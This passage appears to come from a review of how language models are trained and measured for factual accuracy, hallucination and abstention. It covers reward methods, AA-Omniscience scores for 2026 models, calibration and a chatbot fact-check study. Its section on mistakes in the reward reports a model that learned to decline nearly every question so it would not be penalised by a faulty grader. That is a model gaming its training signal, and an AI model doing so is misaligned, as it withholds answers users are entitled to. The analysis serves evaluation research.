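The method still raised average accuracy on five sets of factual questions, from 40.7% to 45.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3-8B. These gains reflect more right answers, since a refusal lowers accuracy as much as an error does. But the reward also included ordinary credit for right answers. Ma and Hewitt found that such credit can improve recall without any check on the reasoning, as did Yang and colleagues. In the one model that Fan and colleagues examined, the precision of the facts in the chain of thought rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%, so more accurate reasoning is unlikely to explain much of the gain.

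Wei and colleagues got a similar result when they added a reward for reasoning quality to TruthRL. One of the three versions they tried raised the reasoning score from 56.6% to 59.1%, but none improved the final answers.

Refusals can also make these methods look better than they are. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the released KnowRL model's SimpleQA score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the published gain. But the score excludes refusals, and the model declined most of the questions.

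### Mistakes in the reward

A model trained against a checker also learns from the checker's errors. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded TruthRL's answers with a simple rule, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. Such rules often reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, and if answering is rarely rewarded, declining is the better policy.

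Errors in checking long answers are harder to see. Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims with labels that two of them had assigned by hand. Where the two labellers agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Most of its mistakes therefore penalize claims that deserved credit. A reward based on these verdicts would favor well-documented facts over obscure ones, even when the model could state both correctly.

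Measured precision also depends on the evidence used to check the claims. When the researchers checked the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Chen and colleagues used different language models for training and final evaluation, but both stages relied on VeriScore's procedure and web search, and no human checked the results. Their gain could partly reflect a better fit to that procedure.

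### Caution on new topics

The caution a model learns on one set of short questions carries over fairly well to others. TruthRL trained Llama only on CRAG, but on Natural Questions without documents, the model's wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% while its right answers stayed at about 44%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, wrong answers fell from 64.7% to 16.0% and right answers from 10.5% to 8.2%. The model also didn't become overly cautious in mathematics, where it solved 84.6% of GSM8K's word problems, compared with 83.0% before training.

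The result depends on the model and the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, TruthRL's reward lowered Llama's share of right answers on biomedical questions by 17 points, while KARL did not lower it. Mohamadi and colleagues' medical models kept their accuracy above the required threshold on long clinical cases, even though they were trained on short questions. With a penalty of 1, the model answered 76% of the clinical cases and got 57% of those answers right, while it answered 54% of the familiar questions and got 59% of those right.

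Training a model to leave false claims out of long answers, such as biographies, may not teach it to admit ignorance when asked for a single fact. Amatya and colleagues gave SimpleQA to the model they had trained with Chen and colleagues' method. Before training, the model declined 81% of the questions and got 15% wrong. After training, it declined 41% and got 53% wrong, while right answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. The initial stage of imitating examples may have caused much of this change, since the reinforcement learning that followed barely changed accuracy.

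## What frontier models of 2026 show

In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied on a broad index of AI capability, but Astra was much more likely to give a false answer when it did not know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon gave a false answer to 15% of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 51% for Astra on the questions it failed. Both are among the strongest reasoning models available, so reasoning ability can't explain the gap.

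### Measuring recall and restraint

Those figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

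According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer in their own words without tools, so they rely on parametric knowledge, the facts stored in their weights. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

Let R be the share of all questions that a model gets right and W the share it gets wrong. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is

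score = 100 × (R − W)

A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The second measure is the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = W / (1 − R)

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released around the start of September, had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it got 67.2% of the questions right, so it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the remaining 32.8%, or 23.8% of all questions. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions, so about 2.4% of its responses were partly correct and 6.6% were refusals. Excluding the partly correct responses, 74% of its answers were right.

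The hallucination rate depends heavily on how willing a model is to answer, even when its calibration stays the same. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions. If it answers everything, half its answers are wrong and its hallucination rate is 100%. If it answers only when it is more than 50% confident, it gets 37.5% of the questions right and 12.5% wrong, for a rate of 20%. With a threshold of 90%, it gets 9.5% right and 0.5% wrong, for a rate of about 0.6%. The main scores in these three cases are 0, 25 and 9, so the lowest hallucination rate doesn't come with the best score.

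Very small models can therefore have very low rates. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model without reasoning, had the lowest rate, 1%. It presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer, which may have been most of the test.

The rate also behaves oddly for models that know a great deal, because every right answer shrinks the number it is divided by. In version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' overall capability index, accuracy on this test has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, has a weight of 5%. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals per 100 questions contributes

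10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points

If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, it contributes

10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00 points

The extra right answer slightly lowers the total. The shares of right and wrong answers are easier to interpret than the hallucination rate, and readers can calculate both from the published figures.

### Similar scores from different habits

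The table gives results on the original version of the test. The figures for wrong answers, the share of answers that were right, and the score with a penalty of 3 are calculated. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right among answers | Main score | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 74% | 43 | −4 |
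| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 75% | 43 | −1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 51% | 77% | 43 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 62% | 72% | 37 | −11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 15% | 87% | 42 | 28 |

The main scores of Fable 5.1, Astra and Argon are almost equal, but Fable 5.1 made about three times as many false statements as Argon. It also answered 17% more of the questions correctly. If the two models did equally well on the questions Argon answered, Fable 5.1 was right on about 51% of the additional questions it answered. A score that weights right and wrong answers equally is almost the same whether a model answers those questions or declines them.

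Someone brainstorming or checking every answer might prefer Fable 5.1. Users who act on the answers directly would probably prefer Argon, which scores far higher when a wrong answer loses three points. With that penalty, Fable 5.1 scores slightly lower than a model that declines every question.

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ in a similar way. Fable 5.1 answered more questions, and its shares of right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 points. Artificial Analysis notes that the two effects cancel out. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model Artificial Analysis had tested, although only about half of its additional answers were right.

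A model's accuracy and its tendency to guess also seem to have different causes. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that in the benchmark's first results, from November 2025, accuracy rose strongly with model size but the hallucination rate did not track size. Artificial Analysis' June 2026 results for Fable 5 again point to a strong link between size and accuracy among open-weight models. A larger model can store more facts, but whether it guesses when it doesn't know something appears to depend more on how its developer trained it.

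### Google's falling error rate

Google's models show this separation most clearly. Gemini 3 Pro led the original rankings with a score of 13, when only four of 40 models scored above zero. It led because of its accuracy, despite a high hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that this rate fell by 38 percentage points in the next version.

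Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 in later results from Artificial Analysis. That score and the accuracy figures published for Argon are enough to estimate what changed across the three models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 87% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 7.5% | 15% | 42 |

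The share of correct answers barely changed, while wrong answers fell by about four fifths. These figures are approximate because they combine rounded numbers from different dates. Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed its grading in August, but reported only a slight rise in scores across the tests it updated.

The overall capability score rose from 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 53 for Argon, partly because Argon had a lower hallucination rate. Argon also did much better on tasks that require long sequences of actions. It scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work at a computer's command line, 53 points higher than the older model. Its recall of facts was 5 points lower despite its better problem-solving, and it was more factually reliable because it answered fewer questions.

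Argon was selective about which questions to decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the older model, answered about 77% of the questions, and Argon answered about 57.5%. If Gemini had declined that many more questions at random, the share of all questions it answered correctly would have dropped by about 14 points. Argon's share was only 5 points lower than Gemini's. The two models may differ in factual knowledge, but this is decent evidence that Argon can distinguish many of the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right.

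Google's smaller models changed in the same direction. In Artificial Analysis' May 2026 results, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 61%, down 31 points from Gemini 3 Flash. This drop accounted for most of the 11-point rise in the model's main score.

The cause of Argon's lower rate is unclear. Artificial Analysis reported the rate without explaining it. The first 90 pages of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) have sections on safeguards, misuse and loss of control, but none on factual accuracy.

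The pattern resembles the effect of TruthRL's reward on Llama when it answered from memory, which was a steep fall in wrong answers and a small fall in right ones. A similar reward could plausibly explain Argon's results, but so could a different instruction to the model or fine-tuning on examples of refusals. Test scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI's models changed in the same direction, but by less. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in one set of earlier results, with 57% right, but its score was only 20. That implies it answered about 37% of the questions wrong, roughly twice Astra's share. Astra also got more questions right, so it improved both by recalling more and by guessing less.

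Anthropic's relative position on the test has almost reversed. When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models did well mainly because they hallucinated less, while those from OpenAI and xAI did well because of their accuracy. By September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on record but a higher hallucination rate than its main rivals from Google and OpenAI.

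### Why Argon's rate fell again

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published from the original set, added new questions, and corrected ambiguous or mistaken ones. On this version, Argon's hallucination rate is 4%, compared with 15% a few weeks earlier.

Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Removing easy questions can't explain the fall by itself. The hallucination rate is calculated only from responses that were not correct, so removing questions Argon got right leaves it unchanged. The change must come from the new, corrected or other removed questions, or from differences in the model or how the company tested it. Google had released Argon only to selected users when the September results appeared.

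Corrections to the test could have a large effect on a cautious model's measured error rate. Suppose that 3% of the original questions had wrong answer keys, and that Argon and Fable 5.1 both answered all of these correctly but were marked wrong. The faulty keys would account for 40% of Argon's apparent errors but only about 13% of Fable 5.1's. The 3% figure is a guess, because Artificial Analysis does not say how many questions it corrected. Still, measuring the error rate of a model that makes very few mistakes requires an unusually accurate answer key.

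Another common worry is that developers train on published questions. Artificial Analysis checked this by comparing scores on the public and private parts of version 1.1. Across 86 models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. Models evidently had no general advantage on the public questions when the new version launched.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads version 1.1 with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original test, so Fable 5.2's 24-point gain over Fable 5.1's original score suggests a real improvement. About 87% of the answers Fable 5.2 gave were right, compared with 74% for Fable 5.1 on the original questions.

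Argon still made far fewer errors. Its hallucination rate was 4%, so it was wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. If its accuracy was still 50%, it was wrong on about 2% of all questions and right on about 96% of those it answered. Its accuracy can't have been much above 65%, because its main score would then have been among the top three, which all belong to Fable 5.2.

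At 50% accuracy, Argon would give 29 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.2 and 10 fewer wrong ones. About three quarters of Fable 5.2's additional answers would be right. Fable 5.2 would better suit a user who accepts answers with a 60% chance of being right, while Argon would better suit one who needs 90%.

A well-calibrated model that stated its confidence could serve both users, but AA-Omniscience can't show whether any of these models could do that, because it records whether a model answered but doesn't score how confident it was. Fable 5.2 might have been less confident in the 13% of its answers that were wrong, or equally confident in all of them.

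### The effect of more thinking

Comparing different models mixes the effect of thinking with those of size, training data and caution. Running one model at several effort settings better isolates the effect of thinking. The table uses version 1.1 for Fable 5.2 and the original version for Opus 5, whose figures come from another set of Artificial Analysis results. The share of wrong answers is calculated.

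| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 77% | 13% | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra-high | 78% | 13% | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high | 60% | 25% | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | 61% | 24% | 37 |

Each model except Astra gained a point or two from more effort. Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 66% at extra-high effort to 67% at maximum. Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at both extra-high and maximum.

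Gains this small may be noise. With 3,000 questions and one attempt at each, an accuracy near 78% has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Comparing two settings on the same questions is more precise, but a one-point difference could still be due to chance. The three Claude models all changed in the same direction, which is slightly stronger evidence than any single comparison.

Anthropic's safety system can route a flagged question to an older model to answer. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. For Fable 5.1, the fallback models produced about 4% of the output text. The results therefore describe the service users receive, which includes some answers from models other than the one named in the table.

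The flat results fit the finding that a moderate amount of thinking retrieves most of what a model can recall. But Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 made no more errors at maximum effort than at high effort, and perhaps slightly fewer, whereas Zhao and colleagues saw wrong answers increase with more thinking in several 2025 models. The newest models may have learned not to guess after longer reasoning, though a comparison that starts at high effort could miss an increase at lower levels.

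These settings also cover only the top of the range. Across all the company's tests, Fable 5.1 generated 13.1 million tokens at low effort and 143.7 million at maximum, and its overall capability score rose from 58 to 66. The large gains in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments came from turning thinking on, and none of these comparisons includes that step.

### Confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Its standard instructions ask for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. AA-Omniscience does not collect confidence scores. Artificial Analysis measured 55.5% accuracy for Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam and 59.1% for Fable 5.1.

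An overconfident model's ECE on this test falls when its accuracy rises, even if its stated confidence stays the same. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.85 if it gets 10% of the questions right and 0.36 if it gets 59.1% right. The accuracy gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would by itself lower ECE by 0.036. Only a larger fall would show that the model had become less overconfident in what it states, and even that would not show that it could tell which of its answers were wrong.

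A newer edition, HLE-Diamond, could provide a better test. Half of its 1,000 questions mainly require reasoning, and half mainly require knowledge. Researchers could compare ECE and AUROC on the two halves, using the same models and instructions, to see whether confidence is more accurate for derived answers than for recalled ones. Artificial Analysis uses the prompt that asks for confidence, but publishes only accuracy for the full set and for each half.

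### Better calibration without better discrimination

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tracks calibration and discrimination separately, but for AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks rather than for single factual answers. It covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released over 24 months, and uses GAIA, a set of open-ended questions for AI assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service.

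Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on some tests but not others, and sometimes got worse. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy.

The Princeton team sees the better calibration as evidence that deliberate optimization works, and suggests that developers have not yet targeted discrimination. That may be right, but the team also found that accuracy rose steadily, which could have lowered the calibration error on its own. Discrimination did not improve steadily, which is what one would expect if rising accuracy were the main cause.

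A further finding could help explain the weak discrimination. Agents that can complete a task often fail to do so every time. The Princeton researchers compare pass@k, the measure used in the recall experiments, with pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

An agent with an 80% chance of success on every attempt has a pass@3 of 99% and a pass^3 of 51%.

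Inconsistency across attempts at the same task limits how well an agent can predict its failures. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20. It could in principle learn which tasks are which and reach an AUROC of 1. Another agent has an 80% chance of completing each task. Before it starts, the best it can do is state 80% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but gives an AUROC of 0.5. It can do better only by noticing signs of success or failure during the attempt.

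Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their attempts vary more. If so, greater capability could make failures harder to predict even while it makes them rarer.

Predictability, which includes both calibration and discrimination, improved almost everywhere when the researchers used only τ-bench tasks they had checked for grading mistakes. If the grader marks a correct result as a failure, an agent that was rightly confident looks overconfident. Some of the apparent weakness of current models may therefore come from grading mistakes.

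### Everyday questions

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested chatbots on questions closer to ordinary use than requests for obscure facts or percentages. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the responses to 22 questions by hand for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

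The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the most sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, including policies and figures that had since changed. Several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

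Full Fact uses "confidence problem" to mean something broader than the numerical confidence that most calibration studies measure. Its transparency criterion covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, acknowledges limitations and separates fact from opinion. A chatbot can fail this criterion by leaving out a caveat, even if it never states a percentage.

Several of the failures resemble wrongly answering an unanswerable question in AbstentionBench more than failing to recall a fact. A question about a British rule may have no single right answer until the user says which nation they live in. A chatbot may remember the English rule correctly and be justifiably sure of it, yet mislead someone in Scotland. To avoid the error, it has to notice that the question is incomplete, and accurate confidence in its memory doesn't help it do that.

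Day-to-day changes in answers also matter for users. Full Fact could detect the inconsistency because it asked repeatedly, but users usually ask once. Suppose a chatbot gives the right figure on eight days out of ten. Agreement among repeated answers would suggest about 80% confidence, but someone who asks on one of the other two days sees only a fluent wrong answer.

The study can't estimate how often chatbots mislead people in general, because it uses 22 questions chosen by the charity. Each question accounts for 4.5% of the total, and repeating the questions daily doesn't broaden the range of topics. The study's strength is that people checked the answers against rules and figures that affect users' rights and entitlements, which a large, automatically graded recall test can easily miss.
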